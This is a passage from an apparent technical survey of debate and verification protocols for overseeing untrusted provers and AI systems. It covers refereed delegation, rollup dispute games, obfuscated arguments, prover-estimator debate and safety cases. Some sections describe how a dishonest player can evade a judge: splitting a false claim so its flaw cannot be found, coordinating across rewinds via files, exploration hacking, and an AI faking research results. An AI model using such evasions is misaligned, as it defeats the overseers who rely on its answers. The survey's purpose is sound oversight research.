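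A rule's error is the judge's expected loss from sometimes failing to favour the right player. In the simplest version, this is the probability that the wrong player wins. The players' choices form a zero-sum game, so linear programming can compute the error.

In the main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually raised or lowered productivity. Two economists with opposed interests each submit four historical examples, and the politician can verify all eight. One economist has 32 genuine examples to choose from and the other has 8, so both can easily find four. But the first can choose four in 35,960 ways, and the second in only 70. The politician can detect this difference with a rule that favours examples with an irrelevant feature, such as coming from a country with a seven-letter name, because the economist with more examples is more likely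 to have some that fit.

If neither economist knows what the other can cite, the politician can publish a random ranking of all possible submissions and let the higher-ranked one win. The wrong economist then has the highest-ranked available submission with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

If they do know, a different rule works even better. The politician marks about 0.45% of the possible submissions at random, separately for each economist, and a marked submission beats an unmarked one. When both are marked, the winner depends on a coin flip the politician made and published beforehand. The right economist averages about 162 marked submissions, while the wrong one has none about 73% of the time. Even if the wrong economist has one or two, the right one can almost certainly find a submission that beats them all. Heckett and Conitzer prove that some rule of this kind is right at least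 99.99% of the time.

Finding a perfect rule is much harder. Heckett and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, whether or not the players know each other's options. The proof translates a logical formula into a list of scenarios so that any perfect rule must contain values that make the formula true. Finding the lowest possible error is therefore also hard. These results also measure difficulty relative to the size of the complete table of arguments, which is already enormous in the example. With 200 historical periods to choose from, each economist has about 65 million conceivable submissions, so the table has about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries.

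Random rules work well only if the right player has far more arguments than the opponent. If the economists had 9 and 8 examples instead of 32 and 8, they would have 126 and 70 possible submissions, and the ranking rule would pick the wrong economist about 36% of the time.

The results also assume that the politician verifies every example correctly. Suppose instead that the politician would wrongly accept a tenth of the periods that don't support a given side, and that both economists know which ones. The economist with 8 valid examples then has about 27 to choose from, and the one with 32 has about 49. This raises the ranking rule's error from 0.2% to about 7.6%.

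## What can players with limited computing power achieve?

The theorems about PSPACE and EXP assume that the players have unlimited computing power. Real players don't, but most tasks people want done also need less computation. A company that rents computers wants the result of a program that finishes in an hour, not one that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The same ideas work at this scale if the players can run the whole program and the judge does far less work than running it would take.

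### Two servers and one disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, developed a scheme called refereed delegation. A client with a weak computer acts as the judge and gives the same program to two servers. If they report different results, the client searches for a step on which they disagree and carries out that step itself. The client gets the right result as long as one of the servers is honest, and it doesn't need to know which.

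The search resembles the midpoint game, but in that game a player sends the program's whole state in every round, which would be a gigabyte per round for a program with a gigabyte of memory. The servers instead send a hash, a short string, typically 256 bits, that a public function computes from the data. There are far more possible states than hashes, so some states must share one. To prevent a server from sending a hash and later producing different data to match, the scheme needs a collision-resistant function, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. For a good 256-bit function, the general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

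Suppose a program runs for a billion steps, and the dishonest server's run goes wrong just after step 613,000,000. In each round, the client asks both servers for the hash of the state at the midpoint of the disputed range.

| Round | Step | Hashes | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000,000 | same | 500,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000,000 | different | 500,000,000 to 750,000,000 |
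| 3 | 625,000,000 | different | 500,000,000 to 625,000,000 |
| 4 | 562,500,000 | same | 562,500,000 to 625,000,000 |
| 30 | – | – | 613,000,000 to 613,000,001 |

The search takes about 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. As in the game for EXP, it ends with two neighbouring states, and the servers disagree only about the later one.

To carry out the last step, the client needs the few memory cells that the step uses. The servers hash the memory as a Merkle tree. They hash each cell, then each pair of neighbouring hashes, and so on until one hash is left at the top. If there are 2³⁰ cells, a server can prove a cell's content by sending it along with the 30 hashes next to the cell's path up the tree. The client recomputes the top hash and compares it with the one both servers agreed on. It then carries out the step and uses the same 30 hashes to compute the new top hash.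 If the step uses three cells, the whole dispute takes about five kilobytes of messages.

The honest server's extra computing is at most one more run of the program, plus the hashing. It keeps a copy of the last agreed state and runs the program from there to the next midpoint, which takes 500 million steps the first time, then 250 million, and so on.

Here the players' limits make the judge's task easier. A server with unlimited power could find two memories with the same hash and present whichever suited it. If the client assumes that no server can do this, it can work with a 32-byte hash instead of a gigabyte of memory. It can also make every message public, whereas the game for EXP depends on secret questions. The assumption is unproved, and it is at least as strong as the conjecture that P differs from NP.

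Canetti and his colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, adapted the method to data that keep growing, such as the public ledger of Bitcoin transactions. Even if nine of ten servers lie, the client can find the honest one by settling at most nine disputes and dropping the loser each time. However, the hashed data structures for 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin data took up about 365 gigabytes on their server.

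### Secret questions instead of hashing

A judge that can question the servers privately does not need the assumption about hashing. Kol and Raz use secret questions like those described for EXP, and their guarantee holds even if the dishonest player has unlimited computing power.

The total message length for a circuit with d layers and r rounds is proportional to d^(1/r). If the circuit has s gates, extra rounds are worth adding until d^(1/r) falls to about log s. For a circuit of 2⁴⁰ gates in 2²⁰ layers, four rounds are enough, since d^(1/4) is 32 and log s is 40. An earlier one-player protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum needs a number of rounds that grows with d itself, which is at least a million for this circuit.

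Canetti, Riva and Rothblum independently found a similar protocol with a single round. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) presents it for circuits whose number of layers grows as a power of log n, where n is the input's length. For these circuits, the protocol needs few bits even with only one round.

### Disputes about money

Some financial systems already settle disputes by bisection. The many computers that maintain a blockchain such as Ethereum each repeat every computation it records, which makes computing there expensive. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts only a short commitment to the result. Whoever posts the result puts down a deposit, or stake. Others can challenge the result with stakes of their own, and a program on the main blockchain acts as the judge.

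*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the game that a rollup called Arbitrum introduced in 2020, and notes that it differs little from the scheme of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. The defender of a result commits to the state at the midpoint of the computation, and the challenger picks a half to dispute. They repeat this until one step remains, which the defender has to prove to the blockchain. The defender can save rounds by dividing the range into more than two parts. With 32 parts, a billion steps need six rounds instead of 30.

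The theorems assume that players answer. In practice a losing player might stay silent, so each player has a chess clock and loses when its time runs out. The clock must also give honest players enough time, because an attacker may be able to keep their messages off the blockchain for a while. Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week for such delays, plus several hours for the moves. One dispute can last for two such periods.

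If anyone can join a game, an attacker can post a false result and have accomplices post the true one, challenge the attacker, and deliberately lose as slowly as possible. Arbitrum's game let each participant fight only one dispute at a time, so the honest participants had to wait. According to Alvarez and colleagues, an attacker who pays for N stakes can cause a delay of about 2N clock periods, or about 20 weeks with ten stakes and a one-week period. Arbitrum therefore admitted only an approved group of participants.

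BoLD, which Arbitrum's developers designed as a replacement, prevents participants from defending a true result badly. Each participant has to commit to every intermediate state at the outset, using one hash tree for the entire run. If the commitment is correct, only one midpoint fits it in each round, so honest participants can take over its defence, whoever posted it. All disputes end within two clock periods, however many attackers take part. But participants have to hash all the intermediate states, which isn't feasible for a run of 2⁵⁵ steps. They can instead hash 2³⁰ states at intervals of 2²⁵ steps, and then repeat the process inside the disputed interval.

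A rival system from Optimism gives each side 3.5 days on its clock, according to OP Labs' *The game's afoot*. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* specifies that players first search for the disputed block of transactions and then for the disputed machine instruction. Deposits rise as a dispute gets deeper. In Base's *Bond Incentives*, which documents a rollup with the same design, they range from 400,000 to 300 million units of computing on Ethereum, or 0.08 to 60 ether (Ethereum's currency) at the price the document assumes. The smallest and largest deposits are each about twice the cost they are meant to cover.

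Base's *Fault Dispute Game* describes "freeloader claims", moves after which the game still reaches the right result but pays some of the deposits to the wrong people. People who refute false results may stop if they lose their reward, but the guarantee depends on at least one of them taking part.

### When a step is a question for a person

In all these schemes, the judge can carry out the disputed step itself, but some tasks include steps that need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is fair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) models such tasks as a program that takes T steps and can query an oracle. The oracle again represents human judgement, or other outside information such as search results. Only the judge asks real people, while the players can predict what a person would answer but may lie about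 it.

The debate theorem of 2018 allowed the honest player exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit that player to time proportional to T log T, where T is the number of steps the program under debate takes. For a billion steps, this is about 30 billion, up to a constant factor. They also limit the judge to a constant number of questions to people, regardless of T. They prove that for any polynomial-time program, under certain conditions, the honest player can still win with a probability above 1/2 against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

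When people always give the same answer to the same question, the players can use the method described earlier for circuits. The yes-player writes down the whole run, including every answer it expects from a person, and the no-player names the first wrong entry for the judge to check. The judge asks a person only if that entry is a human answer. To check every clause of a 10,000-clause contract, the players must read all of it, but the person might read only one clause.

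Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a run may have no single correct record. The yes-player then has to state the probability of each answer. Both players can contribute random numbers that determine which answer the run uses. If the no-player disputes a probability, the judge asks the question several times and checks how often the answer is yes.

A few answers can't reveal a small error in a probability, so small errors must not affect the result much. The theorem for variable answers requires that if every probability changes by at most δ, the program's chance of returning yes changes by at most Kδ, for some constant K. A program that picks one of 1,000 questions at random and returns the answer has K = 1. But suppose a program returns yes only if all 1,000 answers are yes, and each is yes with probability 99.9%. Its chance of returning yes is about 37%,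 and it drops to about 14% if each probability falls to 99.8%, so K is at least 232. To measure a probability to within 1/K, the judge needs on the order of K² answers, which here is over 50,000, far more than the 1,000 needed to ask every question.

The theorems also cover a player that proposes its own solution, such as a plan, and defends it in steps that a person could check. The judge learns whether the plan passes the test but not whether a better one exists, and the player still has to find the plan.

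Players with limited computing power can't solve PSPACE-complete problems unless P equals PSPACE, because the honest player no longer has exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the players must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check with enough care. This excludes, for example, a system that recognises tumours in scans but can't explain how. The honest player must also be able to rerun its opponent's argument, which rules out the obfuscated arguments discussed in the next section.

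### Replacing the opponent with robustness

All the schemes so far need an honest player who can notice errors. That may be too much to assume if both players are AI systems that nobody has reason to trust.

A single untrusted player is often enough for ordinary programs. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* that a player can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem that a program can solve in T = n^(O(log n)) steps. The player needs time polynomial in T, whereas the general proof for PSPACE may need exponential time.

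The earlier example of the offensive replies showed that no efficient single-player proof can work for every program that consults an oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore replace the honest opponent with an assumption about the program. They call a program ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

A false result then requires many false answers, which the judge can find by sampling. If ε is 1%, a player that defends a false result must get more than 1% of the answers wrong, and the chance that 459 random checks miss all of them is below 1%. The player could also cheat by correctly answering questions that the program doesn't ask. The judge therefore needs proof that the program asks the sampled questions, which is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi have the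 player send a checksum of each batch of questions and answers at the start, so that it can't change them later.

The judge can save time by asking people more questions. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the judge's time grows roughly with εℓD + 1/ε + n, where ℓ is the number of oracle questions in the computation, D is the depth of the circuit and n is the input's length. For a million oracle questions and a depth of 100, ignoring n and the smaller factors, the judge needs about a million steps and 100 answers from people when ε = 1%. A program that tolerates 1% of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the judge can use ε = 0.01% instead, which takes only 20,000 steps but about 10,000 answers.

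Other versions rely on cryptography and are secure only against players limited to polynomial time. One version needs a constant number of rounds and about 1/ε questions. Another is not robust but needs only one question, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but each new value may depend on every entry, so the judge needs a trustworthy source for those values. Nothing similar is available for human judgement.

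It is unclear how many real tasks are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that people could add redundancy by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. This helps against random mistakes but not against a player that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose the result depends on each of 1,000 questions, and nine people answer each one. The player can reverse the result by falsifying five of the 9,000 answers, or 0.06%. Without repetition, it would have to falsify one of 1,000, or 0.1%. The judge would need about 2,000 random checks to find one of the five with probability 2/3, which is twice the number of questions. Robustness has to come from how the program combines its answers, for instance by taking a majority over all 1,000 questions.

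### Rewinding a single player

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about the program but also lets the judge rewind a player that is an AI model. The judge can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else. Cross-examination, described earlier, uses saved copies in the same way, but an opponent chooses the questions.

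The player first computes a long encoded record of the run, including all the oracle's answers, but doesn't send it. To read each symbol, the judge returns the player to the moment when the record was complete and asks for that symbol. The player can't remember the other questions, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the record in advance. The judge can therefore treat the record as fixed without having to receive all of it.

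The judge studies the program once, in time roughly proportional to its size. After that, each check takes time nearly linear in the length of the input and output, plus about 1/ε, and needs about 1/ε questions to the oracle. The player takes about as long as it takes to run the program. The scheme uses no cryptography, and a cheating player succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power.

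However, Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the player can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind. For example, an AI system that can write to a file or send itself a message could coordinate its answers across rewinds.

In the main experiment, the oracle was a small program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The largest computation contained 67 million questions to this oracle, and the judge typically checked about 76 of them. The target error probability was 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. If the judge samples uniformly, 76 checks can meet this target only when at least 30% of the answers behind a false result are wrong, so the test computations must have been extremely robust. The judge saved time only on computations with more than about seven million questions. On the largest, it took an eighth of the time needed to run the computation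 directly.

In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic commitments in a recent proof system for ordinary computations with rewinding, which made the player about twice as fast. They also want to avoid cryptography because AI systems have recently produced results, still under review, that would weaken some of its assumptions if correct.

### Keeping the evidence secret

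Sometimes the judge isn't supposed to see the evidence. An employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but not what is in the employee's medical records. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a judge that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) whether such proofs are possible when an oracle, such as a doctor, must judge the evidence.

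In general they aren't, even if the judge may run for as long as the whole computation takes, or longer. For example, suppose a table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows of 100 random bits each. The player claims to know a row that contains only zeros, and the oracle reveals one bit at a time to anyone who names its row and column. There is about a 37% chance that no such row exists. A dishonest player can then pick any row, pretend it is all zeros, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest player would. The judge can expose the lie only by looking at a bit in that row, but the player keeps secret which row it is.

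Having an opponent doesn't solve this problem. If both players know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the honest player knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that the impossibility still holds.

The solution is to have the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The player collects signed answers to all the program's questions, then proves in zero knowledge that it has valid signatures and that the program accepts those answers. Checking a signature is an ordinary computation with known code, so standard proof methods apply. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, the judge does little work and the player does a polynomial amount.

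This scheme works for every program, robust or not, and needs no honest opponent, but it relies on a signer that sees all the questions, signs only genuine answers and keeps the key safe. For a database, the signer could be a secure computer chip. If the oracle is a doctor, the scheme saves the judge's time but not the doctor's, because the doctor has to answer and sign every question the program asks. In doubly-efficient debate, the players predict nearly all the answers, and people supply only a few.

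## What if a false argument is too costly to refute?

In doubly-efficient debate, the yes-player writes out its whole argument and the no-player goes through it. When an argument is too long for that, the players can split a claim into parts and argue about one of them, as in the midpoint game. The no-player then has to know which part of a false claim is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that a dishonest player can often split a claim so that nobody knows which part is false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

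### A flaw that neither player can find

Their simplest example is about prime numbers. We can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. A computer can quickly run the same test on a 617-digit number, but if that number is the product of two large random primes, there is no known practical way to find them.

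Suppose the yes-player falsely claims that such a number N is prime. It argues that no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides N, and splits this into two claims, one about the lower part of the range and one about the upper part. It chooses the dividing point so that the smaller factor seems equally likely to be in either part. Both players have run the test, so both know that one of the claims is false. But a no-player that could always pick the false one would end up with a factor of N, which it has no practical way to find.

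The no-player therefore has to guess. After 100 rounds, the chance that the players are still arguing about a false claim is less than one in 10³⁰. The judge almost certainly ends up checking a number that doesn't divide N, and so wrongly rules for the yes-player even though the check itself is correct.

The debate theorem is still true, but its proof assumes that the players have unlimited computing power. The proof first shows that a false claim always has a false part, which holds here too. The no-player then picks that part, but a real player may not be able to find it.

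The same trick works outside number theory. To defend a false claim F, a player can choose a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, then assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Anyone who is unsure about A is equally unsure which assertion to attack. Barnes and Christiano give a similar way to split each assertion again without adding a second false one, so after 20 rounds exactly one of 1,048,576 assertions is false.

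Barnes and Christiano first encountered the problem in the physics debates that also led to cross-examination. Dishonest debaters chose sub-claims that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying, and the only way to find the flaw was to go through the argument step by step. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws faster.

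The judge can't reject every argument like this, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest opponent can say that an honest argument must contain an error somewhere, though it doesn't know where. Any one step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the obfuscated one. In the prime-number case, the honest player might persuade the judge that an error in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of N. But the honest physics arguments were also long, and two of them already had around 30 steps with less than half written out.

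Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the players are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only claims in MA, the class in which a yes-input has a written proof that a randomised polynomial-time judge can check. They had hoped debate would reach further, because experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check.

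*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes one attempted remedy. The no-player multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the yes-player whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, the no-player produces the factor, which shows that the yes-player claims knowledge it doesn't have. For this remedy to work, the no-player must be able to create test questions that resemble the disputed one and whose answers it knows. For some problems, including certain puzzles based on hash functions, creating such a question is as hard as answering one.

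### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025) describes a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true. Under the rules as revised in July 2026, a debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. The judge's program draws an answer with that probability and pays Alice a small amount if it matches hers.
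2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The program draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true, scoring 1 if so and 0 if not. If Alice said "too low", she receives this score minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing.
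5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it, using the probability Bob has just given it.
6. At the last level, the judge evaluates the claim directly, and this verdict replaces the draw.

The payments grow by a fixed factor, ρ, from each level to the next. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Step 4 penalises Bob for contradicting himself. Suppose he gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply a 70% chance. If Alice said that 20% was too low, she gains an average of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 times the factor for that level.

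Suppose Alice falsely claims that the 617-digit number is prime and splits the range of possible factors into four parts, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor. Bob says that the number has no chance of being prime and that exactly one of her four sub-claims is false, with a 25% chance for each. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then picks one part, whose sub-claim Bob considers 75% likely to be true. If she says "too low" and the judge settles it, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Alice can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

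For more complicated arguments, the proof constructs probabilities whose errors Alice can't exploit. It starts by giving every combination the same probability, then looks for a test, built from a few runs of Alice's strategy, that detects an error. It adjusts the probabilities to remove that error and repeats. After 2^q/δ² adjustments, up to a constant factor, no such test gains more than δ on average.

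Bob can apply all these adjustments with a fairly small circuit that runs Alice's strategy many times. The bound on the circuit's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about a billion for ten. Finding the right adjustments is much harder, because it requires the true answers. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that an exponential-time search is probably unavoidable. The proof therefore shows that Bob has a good strategy, but not how to find it efficiently.

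### What the guarantee covers

The theorem is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as possible. The leader chooses the strategy that does best against that response. In the games described earlier, a player loses nothing by announcing its mixed strategy first, because of the minimax theorem. Here the order matters because Bob's strategy is built from Alice's and needs somewhat more computing power, so Alice has to be the leader.

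If Alice can split each claim suitably and knows the answer to every sub-claim, she can guarantee herself a certain average payment whatever Bob does. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 90% of that amount, so at equilibrium she answers nearly all questions correctly. But the guarantee is an average over questions, so she could still get a rare question wrong every time it comes up.

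The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it guarantees that 95% of answers are correct only if Alice has a suitable argument for all but about two questions in a million. An honest Alice facing an honest Bob then earns 1/4,096 of the largest possible payment at the last level.

A suitable argument must also be stable, because Bob can misuse his freedom to spread doubt across sub-claims. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 sub-claims, all true and all needed. Bob says that the claim has no chance of being true, then that exactly one sub-claim is false but he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true, which is consistent with his other statements and only one percentage point too low. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases.

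An argument is ρ-stable if misjudging each sub-claim with probability at most ε makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors overlap. The argument with 100 necessary sub-claims is only 100-stable, since a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If an argument is ρ-stable and Bob is wrong about the conclusion by ε, he must either contradict himself or be wrong by at least ε/ρ about some sub-claim. The payment on that sub-claim is ρ times as large, so the error stays worth at least as much to Alice as she follows it down to the last level.

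If Alice's argument isn't stable, she may lose even when she is right, but she still can't expect to gain by being dishonest. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. The first version of the protocol defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.

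### Sampling the evidence

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including those three, presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a preset limit, ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend on how the conclusion follows from the sub-claims, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer was right.

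In the earlier example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one. Bob has a 1/50 chance of picking it, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. With a limit of ρ = 4, he can instead win by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive.

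Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity for any kind of argument. A sensitive block is a set of Alice's answers that would reverse her conclusion if they were all wrong. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the answers. In the example with 66 papers, any 17 supporting papers form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of 1/17. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4 by working with fractions of a large number of papers.

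Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block with weight at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. An argument has fractional block sensitivity at most ρ exactly when it is ρ-stable, so both protocols accept the same arguments.

Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table applies this bound to five levels with 99 sub-claims per claim. A complete search would have to examine 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims at the bottom level.

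| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1.98 | about 30 |
| Two thirds support it, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1,024 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 312.5 million |
| All 99 support it, and all are necessary | 99 | 9.5 billion |

In the second row, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning each play against a false claim. If they play 4,714 times, his chance of catching Alice at least once is about 99% or more. A person answers only one question per play. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every play. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human answer in total, but the players would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims.

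### Guarantees for each question

The new guarantee holds in the worst case. Bob's sampling rule catches Alice with at least the stated probability on any false claim, even if it is the only claim they ever debate and she has unlimited computing power. Bob doesn't need to study her strategy or know which sub-claims are false. In prover-estimator debate, however, he must know what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two have the same abilities.

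Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. This is true for Alice when her answer is right and she has a stable argument, because she then always wins. It is only approximately true for Bob. In a single play, if Bob knows where the flaw is, he would do better to go straight to it than to sample. Once the players have repeated the game enough times, sampling wins almost every time, so Bob can gain little by doing anything else.

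They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different. However Bob and the judge choose m answers to check, some set of answers would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the probability that they check any answer in that set is at most m/ρ^d. If m is much smaller than ρ^d, they usually can't tell whether those answers are right. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob and the judge must check at least 1,004 answers to be right 99% of the time, compared with 4,714 under the protocol. The 1,004 include answers that Bob looks up or predicts himself, as well as those the judge requests.

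### Which arguments are stable?

The case for stability is that many conclusions depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives empirical science and legal arguments as examples, and suggests distrusting any conclusion that requires every one of many imprecise human judgements to be right. To support a claim that code works, a programmer could run so many tests that a few unreliable ones wouldn't matter.

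Sampling saves Bob nothing on a long chain of reasoning such as a mathematical proof. Every step has to be right, so splitting the proof into parts leaves ρ as large as the number of parts. The same is true of the midpoint game, where both halves of a computation have to be correct. The 2025 protocol's designers hope that a program that checks formal proofs could handle such steps, leaving only the less exact claims for debate. That would not help with a long chain of informal judgements, such as many of the arguments in the physics debates.

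Most real arguments probably mix the two kinds. UK AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a player may restate the question before gathering evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, the evidence is useless. The October protocol can tolerate one such step. If Alice's conclusion needs both a correct restatement and the support of a majority of 99 papers, and 66 support it, the restatement has a weight of 1 and raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9. Over five levels, ρ⁵ grows from about 880 to about 2,800. With 20 necessary steps at each level, ρ⁵ would be about 7.8 million.

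Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that, under the original definition of stability, a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. But they doubt that people can reliably tell whether evidence is independent. The newer definition allows errors to coincide, but it still requires everyone to agree that the conclusion follows from the sub-claims. If all 66 papers rely on one faulty dataset, the conclusion may not follow.

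Beth Barnes, commenting on the 2025 protocol, praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said it doesn't solve the examples from 2020, because it rejects honest arguments of that kind along with the dishonest ones. Her objection also applies to the October protocol, which accepts the same arguments. She also doubted that everything an AI system knows has a short, stable argument behind it. For instance, a system that learned to translate a language from untranslated text might be right about a sentence without having any such argument. But she thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her and said that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

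Barnes would like a protocol that can tell whether the players would have found a flaw if one existed. An honest player could then win with a long, fragile argument, provided it matched the way both players understand the subject. This might get around the lower bound, which assumes that the only way to learn about the answers at the bottom is to look them up one at a time. Li and colleagues also think relaxing that assumption might help, though probably not through the algebra behind IP = PSPACE.

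## Does training find the equilibrium?

The protocols for avoiding obfuscated arguments come with proofs about how well an honest player can do. But developers would train such a player rather than write it by hand, and training only reinforces behavior that has earned more reward. For the theorems to describe a trained system, the game must have an equilibrium in which the judge ends up with correct answers, players that are feasible to build must be able to play it, and training must reach it.

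*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what evidence these claims would need. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for instance by faking results.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
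| At equilibrium, most answers are right | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as a search of every argument, and trials of how well people judge the final questions | Whether real arguments are stable |
| Buildable players can play the equilibrium | A proof that limits the computing power they need | Whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct them |
| Training has settled | Diminishing returns, and outputs that look reasonable | None in principle |
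| It has settled at the equilibrium | A guarantee that the players haven't left much better strategies untried | No known method gives this guarantee |

Rewards level off both at an equilibrium and when training gets stuck. A model might avoid a strategy on purpose so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a certain strong rebuttal. As a partial test, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one player and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen player's reward barely falls, that player probably wasn't holding back.

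There is only weak evidence that learning could reach the equilibrium in a reasonable time. A program can quickly solve a zero-sum game if all the strategies and payoffs are listed in a table, but nobody can write out that table for a debate.

### Learning from regret

Suppose two players repeat a one-turn game many times and adjust their strategies as they go. A player's regret is the total score it would have got by sending the best single message in every round, against the same opposing moves, minus the score it actually got. A learning method is no-regret if the player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

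Some natural methods fail this test, such as always making the best reply to the opponent's last move. In the earlier game with a value of 7/10, a matching rebuttal cuts the yes-player's chance of winning from 1 to 1/4 for evidence A and to 1/2 for evidence B. If both players use this method, play repeats every four rounds. The yes-player's chances in those rounds are 1/4, 1, 1/2 and 1, an average of 0.6875. The no-player rebuts A twice and B twice, so the yes-player would have averaged 0.75 by always sending B. Its average regret stays at 0.0625 per round, however long they play.

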